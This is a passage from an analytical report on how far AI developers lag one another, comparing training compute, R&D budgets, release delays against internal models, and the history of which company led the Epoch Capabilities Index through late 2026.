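The formula also treats an algorithm as equally valuable at every scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with 30 times the compute would therefore get about four times as much benefit from the same invention, making the effective gap about 124-fold. This would make the second row of the table too optimistic for the follower. But the experiments were millions of times smaller than current training runs, and nobody knows whether the effect is as strong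 at today's scale.

### The largest runs and the best models

The table lists training compute alongside the ECI. Most figures come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data. The Grok 3 figures come from an earlier Epoch AI dataset, and the compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the product of its active parameters and tokens.

| Model | Released | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
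| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.4 | – | – |

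Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week apart, but Grok 3 used about 11 times as much training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gap should have put Anthropic about 18 months behind xAI, yet Claude scored three points higher. Five months later, Grok 4 also scored lower than GPT-5, despite being trained with more than seven times the compute. The compute estimates are so uncertain that both ratios could be much smaller. Still, Epoch AI judges in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

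Kimi K2 Thinking shows that training compute can also overstate how far behind a follower is. OpenAI released GPT-4, which used five times as much training compute, in March 2023, so by that measure Kimi was at least 32 months behind. Yet Kimi scored 20 points higher than GPT-4. The first closed models to outscore Kimi, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, came out less than seven months before it.

The 32 months are also much longer than the formula's 21 months because OpenAI's compute grew more slowly than the formula assumes. On these estimates, it rose only about threefold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 1.6-fold a year. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs by any company.

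Smaller runs can produce better models partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. In Epoch AI's list of estimates, the gain from the first reasoning models on tests such as GPQA is equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for this stage, so totals based on parameters and pretraining data may leave much of it out.

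Better data also improves models. Developers now filter their training text heavily, write some of it with other models and pay specialist firms for practice tasks. One such firm, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Models improved considerably that year though training compute grew little, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Training compute also leaves out *inference compute*, the operations a model uses to answer questions. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Reasoning for 32,000 tokens before answering takes 32 times as many. The extra reasoning can raise the model's score considerably, but its training compute stays the same.

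Training compute can hardly be compared for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's May data had no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4 remained the largest run on record. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, may have used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be 210 to 530 × 10^24 FLOP. The guess is based on the size of the computing clusters available at the time.

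### One training run and a company's whole budget

A company's final training run uses only a small part of its research and development compute. Before that run, staff test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model into dollars using chip rental prices, then divided each company's total by its R&D compute spending.

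| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on R&D compute but only 15 to 1 on final runs, so comparing training runs would make MiniMax look much closer to OpenAI than comparing budgets would. This may be because a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. But Z.ai does not fit this pattern, and the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final runs falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

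Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. It puts the spending at $6.8 billion for Anthropic, $180 million for MiniMax and $192 million for Z.ai, but MiniMax's figure covers nine months and Z.ai's covers six. Scaled up to a full year, the two come to about $620 million, so the ratio is about 11 and the claim holds. For R&D compute alone, which excludes the cost of serving customers, the ratio is about 7. If the Chinese companies' spending was rising, both ratios would be somewhat lower. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less reliable than the Chinese companies' filings.

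Among the American companies, total capacity gives a different order from the size of single runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five companies were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Company | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
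| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI had done the largest known training run but had the least computing power of the five. It had put an unusually large amount of compute into single models, while its competitors used more for experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had found.

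Converting a ratio of budgets into months requires the growth rate of budgets, not of training runs. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a tenfold difference in capacity equals a lead of 20 months, and OpenAI led Anthropic by about three months at the end of 2025. The lead may since have shrunk, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

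Total capacity also includes the chips that serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

### Whether compute predicts future leads

The argument for measuring a lead by compute is that compute limits what a follower can do next, whereas test scores show only what it can do now, including anything it has copied. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference. It could invent better algorithms, but richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. OpenAI, for instance, pays junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. The follower could copy the leader's inventions, but the leader can copy too, and a new training run might take three months even if the follower knew at once what to do. Distillation is more promising because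 it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

If this is right, a follower can stay close for years without taking the lead. The compute gap may also matter more in the future, because companies with more compute can run more AI systems to speed up their research.

Training compute has a poor record as a forecast, however. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest Chinese training runs with the largest elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year in other countries. At their own pace, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to match the others' current level, which implies a compute ratio of about 8. The others had been at the Chinese level only 16 months earlier, because their compute was growing faster. But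 DeepSeek released R1 that month, and by Raschka's figures it was only 130 days behind.

The two growth rates also implied that the lag would widen. If the follower's compute grows f-fold a year and the leader's g-fold, the lag grows by 1 − ln f / ln g years every year. Here that is almost four months a year, which would have taken the lag from 16 months to nearly two years by December 2026. Late-2026 estimates of the lag range from about two to nine months. Part of the error may come from the extrapolation, since Epoch AI found by April 2026 that the gap in training compute had grown but not dramatically, though even the original 16 months was far too long.

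Effective compute gives a better estimate of the lag. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, the sixteenfold ratio between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking implies a lag of about eight months, close to the measured lag of just under seven. But this is weak support for the method, because uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone means the estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

Compute has predicted who leads better than it has predicted the size of the lead in months. From 2023 until the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the ECI came from the United States, where the companies with the most compute are. Test scores would have supported the same forecast, though, and assuming that the measured lag would stay the same after early 2025 would have predicted it more accurately than using the compute ratio. Compute is also of little help in ranking companies with similar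 budgets, as the Grok models show. It would be more useful than scores if a large change in the compute gap came before a change in the lag. Epoch AI thinks this could happen in the next two or three years, as American companies build much larger data centres while export controls limit Chinese ones.

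## Release dates and what laboratories hold internally

The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reports in cybersecurity is measured between release dates, as nearly all published lags are. Those are the right dates for a customer, but a laboratory can use a model for months before it sells access, and a spy who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for the release. Laboratories also use their newest models to speed up their own AI research, so a lead in internal models could help the leader build the next one sooner.

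### Correcting a measured lag

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May. The follower finishes an equally good model in August and releases it in September. The measured lag is four months, from May to September, but the internal lag is seven months, from January to August. The general formula is

internal lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

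which here gives 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 months. If both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel and the measured lag is correct. It is therefore not enough to know that the leader holds models back.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a measured lag of 52 days when Moonshot began selling access. If Anthropic had held Claude Fable 5.1 for 42 days before release and Moonshot had held its own model for 14, the internal lag would be 52 + 42 − 14 = 80 days. If the two delays were swapped, it would be 24 days.

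Changes in release delays can also look like changes in the lag. If the leader cuts its delay from seven months to three and the follower's stays the same, the measured lag grows by four months, even though neither company has become faster or slower at building models.

The delays in the formula are those of the two models being compared, so a model the leader is holding back today does not affect a backward-looking lag until a follower reaches that model's level.

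It can also be unclear when a laboratory first "has" a model. The date could be the end of pretraining, the end of post-training or the first day staff use the model for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies may change internal systems continuously, because no customers need a stable version. A release delay is therefore hard to interpret unless its starting point is stated.

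### GPT-4, o3 and Claude Mythos Preview

For a few important models, the developers have published a date from before the release:

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, announcement | 16 April 2025 | at least 3.8 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use of an early version | 7 April 2026, partners only | 1.4 months |
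| Claude Fable 5 | 24 February 2026, as above | 9 June 2026 | 3.4 months |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the months after August 2022 as spent on testing and repeated improvement, so the model that customers got differed slightly from the one that finished training. OpenAI must have had o3 before announcing it, so the time from its announcement to its April release is a minimum estimate of the delay. OpenAI could also have kept improving o3 until its release.

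OpenAI's 117-day delay in releasing o3 is long enough to reverse the order of Google and OpenAI. By release date, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ECI from 31 March 2025 until o3 passed it 16 days later, according to Epoch AI. Assuming o3 was already at least as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2024, Google was ahead internally only if it had held Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than 101 days before release (117 minus 16).

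Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives unusually precise dates. The model looked so capable during training that the company spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence. It held back a general release, which its safety policy did not require, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

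Claude Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so the 3.4 months measure how long the public waited for a model of the same class. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, and Fable 5 scored 160.

This delay makes a large difference to the lag estimated for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it on 16 July. Fable 5, the first model to score higher, had come out 37 days earlier. Anthropic's partners had been using a model of about Fable's ability for 100 days, and its staff had been using an early version for 142. If Moonshot had held Kimi K3 for a month before announcing it, the internal lag would be about 112 days, three times the lag between the public releases. The early version may have been weaker than Kimi K3, in which case the internal lag would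 be shorter.

The release of Fable 5 did not end the delay for every ability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only partners can use. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, and the public was still waiting for Mythos-level ability in that field after 9 June.

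### Google and the Chinese developers

Much less is known about the delays at Google and in China. Epoch AI lists two dates for many models, one for the first publication and one for the release of the version in its data:

| Model | First publication | Version release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 11 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 56 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | none |
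| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | none |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 5 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 19 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | none |

Announcement and release dates do not mark the end of training. A company that announces and releases a model on the same day may have been using it internally for a week or for half a year. The gap between the two dates can also overstate the wait for access, since companies sometimes offer a preview when they announce a model.

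Chinese developers have a short visible delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights about two weeks after the announcement, and it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the true gap. The month is a guess, but it is plausible that the true gap is larger than release dates suggest. Chinese releases can also be delayed, as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 reportedly was in November.

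### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Some of the best evidence of what laboratories hold internally comes from mathematics. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described a result by an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 per cent. The proof also exists in a form that a computer can check.

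Such a result shows that the company had a model this capable by a certain date, but not how long the public will wait for it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If the research version was an early form of Fable 5.1, the delay was at least 22 days, but if it was a different model, the delay could be much longer.

The result also does not measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google, which have unreleased models too and may have tried other problems. A fair test would give the best public model the same problem, with as many attempts and as much computing power. Otherwise, the difference might come from extra attempts or computing power rather than from a better model.

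Results achieved with expert help are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a solution found with Claude's help. Such a result is evidence of a release delay only if the mathematician used a version of Claude that the public could not, and it reflects the mathematician's skill as well as the model's.

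Proofs are easy to check, but other internal reports are less reliable. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff credited it with several major research contributions, but these claims did not hold up when the company investigated them, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that covers an unreleased model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, and proposes this measure as a way to compare developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

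OpenAI calculates log-perplexity by having a model predict each successive token of a text it has not seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. The score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, according to the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token (e^−0.91), and 0.76 to 47 per cent.

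The newest internal model scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. This is direct evidence that OpenAI's internal frontier is ahead of its public one, at least in pretraining. Converting the gap into months has the same problem as converting ECI points. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A difference of 0.03 would be 16 months of progress at the old rate but just over two months at the new one.

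The record can't be used to calculate OpenAI's release delays either. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the chart dates each model by its release or evaluation, not by when its training ended. The internal model may also need months of further training before it is ready for customers, so OpenAI isn't necessarily holding back a finished product.

Comparing companies is harder still. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, but warns that scores also depend on the data and on how each developer splits text into tokens. A comparison would require testing every model on the same text and correcting for the different tokens. OpenAI could not use its private code as that text without showing it to its rivals.

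Even a perfect comparison would cover only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same log-perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (52 per cent, with an interval from 35 to 75). Two companies with equal pretraining loss could therefore be many months apart.

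### What makes delays longer or shorter

Safety work explains much of the known delay. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, and Anthropic needed new classifiers before it could offer Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to government organisations, among others, so that they could evaluate its risks. scaling01 suspects that legal uncertainty about models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities also led American companies to hold models back in the summer of 2026, but offers no direct evidence.

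Serving cost can delay a release even when a model is safe. A company may have enough suitable chips to run a very large model for its own staff long before it has enough to serve millions of customers. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3.

Developers who fear distillation have another reason to delay a release, because competitors can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. A longer delay might then slow the followers as well as hide the leader's progress.

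Competition pushes companies to release models sooner. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. If a company spent seven months testing a model today, a competitor would probably release a more capable one first.

The known delays fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to between three and four months for o3 and Fable 5. This is better evidence for the view that rivalry shortens delays than for the view that delays keep growing. But there are only three cases, measured from different starting points, and the developers may have published the dates because the releases were unusual.

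The spring of 2026 was probably a temporary exception to the decline. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got a comparable model. Once the new classifiers existed, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day, and it did the same with version 5.1 in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for selected organisations first and for all paying users within days, although the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. It is unknown how long OpenAI had been using the model by then.

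scaling01 wrote in July that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training. If that was right about Fable 5.1, its delay was at least six weeks, which is still less than half of Fable 5's.

A shorter delay, like a shorter lag, does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. At the old pace, METR's time horizons doubled about once during a delay as long as GPT-4's, and at the current pace they grow almost as much during Fable 5's 3.4 months.

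### What outsiders could observe

The easiest improvement would be for every system card to include the dates when pretraining ended and when the company first used the model internally. The cards for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview each included one of these dates. If several companies published both, analysts could calculate lags from the same stage of development instead of guessing at the delays before release.

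*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would also explain how these models relate to their public ones and what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to them. Unlike pretraining loss, benchmark scores could be compared across companies. But reports made only every 90 days would leave the date on which a model reached a given level uncertain by up to three months, about as long as the longest public lead since GPT-4. The reports after major updates would therefore be more useful.

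Companies have reason to object to such reports, which could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before the release and might push them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and publishing some of them after a short delay. Late publication does little harm when the lag is measured retrospectively.

Existing laws do not give regulators a reliable way to find out which internal systems exist. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test results and are not independently checked. Those results may not exist, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether companies assess internal systems the way they assess released ones.

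Evaluators working inside the laboratories could measure the lag between companies' internal models. A METR researcher has already spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. That work was about security, but evaluators with similar access to several companies could run the same tests on each company's newest model at the same time. Repeating the tests every month or two would show when each company reached a given score, and the differences between those dates would give the internal lag without any estimate of release delays.

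## How the lead has passed among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Outsiders can't yet rank the laboratories' internal models, so this history compares only released ones. The table lists each period when one company had the best released language model. From March 2023 it uses the ECI, mostly the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Those scores start in 2023, so the first row uses the companies' own test results.

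| Company | Leading models | Took the lead | Stayed first for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | June 2020 | 33 months, then GPT-4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 200 days |
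| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 9 June 2026 | about 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | about 9 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra later that month |

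Between GPT-4's release and 5 December 2026, OpenAI led on about four-fifths of the days, Anthropic on about a sixth, and Google on 39 days.

### Google's unreleased models, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020. A few other companies later offered models of similar size, such as AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 in 2021, but none clearly beat OpenAI's newest version.

Google had stronger models than GPT-3 but did not release them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, reported 60 per cent for Gopher in December 2021 and 68 per cent for Chinchilla in March 2022. Google reported 69 per cent for PaLM a month later. OpenAI eventually reported 70 per cent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022.

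It is hard to tell how long Google was ahead internally, because OpenAI had unreleased models too. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, four months after Google described PaLM, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on the same test. Any internal lead Google had was probably gone by then. The largest version of PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, scored 115 on the ECI, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 113 and far below GPT-4's 126.

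### Changes of leader that are too close to call

GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year even though OpenAI barely improved on it. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, below the original's 126.2. Claude 3 Opus then took first place with 126.5.

A margin of 0.3 points is small compared with Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals, which run from 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and from 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 may have lost its lead in February 2024 or some months later. The lead changed companies nine times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. In eight of those changes, the new leader's interval overlapped the old leader's score or interval. The exception came in September 2024, when the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 (133 to 138) and displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score Epoch AI fixes at 130.

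Two models with overlapping intervals can still differ in capability. Using Epoch AI's Bayesian version of the index, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scores three points lower. If roughly the same odds apply to older pairs, Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5 Pro was probably real, but Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 could easily have been due to chance.

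New data can also change the record of who led. In an earlier Epoch AI table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while GPT-5.2 and its Pro version shared a score of 152.0. On those figures, Google would have stayed first for 79 days, until 5 February 2026. The September table gives GPT-5.2 Pro a separate score of 155.1, which reduces Google's time in first place to 23 days.

For the shortest leads, even the choice of release date matters. The September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025. The earlier table says it was published on 25 March and that the version Epoch AI tested was released on 9 April. When OpenAI released o3, Google had led for 22 days counting from 25 March, 16 from 31 March, or 7 from 9 April.

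### Time in first place and time to match

A model can lose first place quickly even when rivals take a long time to match it, because its own developer may release a better one. OpenAI's o3 was first for 55 days before o3-pro passed it. Google took 216 days to beat o3, and Anthropic took 222.

The next table shows both measures, in months, for five models. A rival matches a model when it releases one with an ECI at least as high.

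| Model | Time in first place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11.6 | – | 11.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 3.4 | – | 5.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.8 | – | 7.3 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | – | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 5.7 | over 4.3 | over 4.3 |

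The last two entries in the bottom row are for waits that had not yet ended, since neither xAI nor Meta had matched GPT-5.5 Pro when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September.

Some of the early waits may be overstated because Epoch AI has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in February 2024, or for the first version of Grok-2, which xAI released that August. Either might have matched GPT-4 sooner than the models that do have scores.

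The waits are also very sensitive to small differences in score. Grok 4 came out less than three months after o3 and scored 146.9 to o3's 147.1. If it had scored 0.2 points higher, xAI's wait would have been 2.8 months instead of 10.1.

The same thing happened during OpenAI's 180 days in first place from December 2025. Anthropic took 126 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, though Claude Opus 4.6 had come within a tenth of a point after 56 days. Anthropic then passed GPT-5.3 Codex after 112 days, GPT-5.4 Pro after 96 and GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. OpenAI was first for six months but was never much more than four months ahead of Anthropic, and its lead shrank for most of that time.

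### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic's lead with Fable 5 lasted all summer, but its successor, Fable 5.1, led for less than a week. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) dates GPT-6 Astra's release to the same week. Both models' scores have since risen by two or three points as more results came in, to 166 for Fable 5.1 and 169 for Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 later also scored 169.

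Google was almost seven months behind by late September. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it released only models from its smaller and cheaper Flash range. The best of these scored 157 in early September, a level OpenAI had passed with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March.

Google closed most of this distance with one model, Gemini 4 Argon. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Google released it to the public on 13 October. According to Mantell and Stewart, Argon scored 166, level with Fable 5.1, which put Google six weeks behind at the public release. The jump looks just as large on the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

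Four weeks later Google briefly had the top score on the new version of that index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon first with 59 points, but only selected users had access to it at the time. Claude Opus 5.5 still led among publicly released models.

Anthropic took the ECI record on 9 November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point improvement corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. OpenAI had followed with GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, third behind the other two companies' newest models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

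### Different leaders for different tasks

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but Fable 5.2 scored much higher when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent in the November 2026 round of that test. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

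In the October round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put both Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor on this work, while OpenAI's showed no improvement.

Seventeen points is a big difference, but the test is small. In October it had 11 tasks and each model got one attempt at each, so a model that scored zero on two tasks lost 18 points. Epoch AI's work is also a narrow sample of office work, since much of it is research, charts and data tools.

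A single lag in months would be uninformative here because it depends on the starting date. Fable 5.1 was the first leading model to score 65 per cent, when it came out on 1 September. Counting from that date, GPT-6.2 Astra was about two and a half months behind in mid-November. But 65 per cent was still the best score from either company until Fable 5.2 appeared on 9 November, and counting from then, the lag was about a week.

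Other evidence also points to Anthropic being stronger at software and OpenAI at mathematics. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for some fields, on the same scale as the general index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures from soon after Astra's release:

| | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
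| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

So OpenAI took the overall lead that week, while Anthropic kept the lead in software. The pattern seems to have held through the next round of releases. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but judge it bad at software engineering. They find Fable 5.2 clever but expensive.

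OpenAI's models are much better at some long tasks. In Epoch AI's tests on the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent, and the other models won almost none.

Google also has a claim to first place. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neon scored 87.4 per cent on LiveBench 2.0 and its two rivals each scored 84.9. This is weak evidence, because the article dates the underlying data to 6 November, before either Neon or Fable 5.2 was released.

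In earlier periods, too, which developer led depended on the measure. In March 2026, people voting on Arena preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to every other model, while OpenAI was first on the ECI. A chronology based on the ECI may therefore underrate Anthropic models that people valued mainly for programming.

### xAI and Meta

Neither xAI nor Meta appears in the table of leaders, but both have come close. Each lag below is the time from the release of the first model with a higher ECI to the release of xAI's or Meta's model.

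| Model | Released | ECI | First model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 139.1 | o1 | 2.0 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3 | 2.8 months |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February 2026 | 152.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 months |
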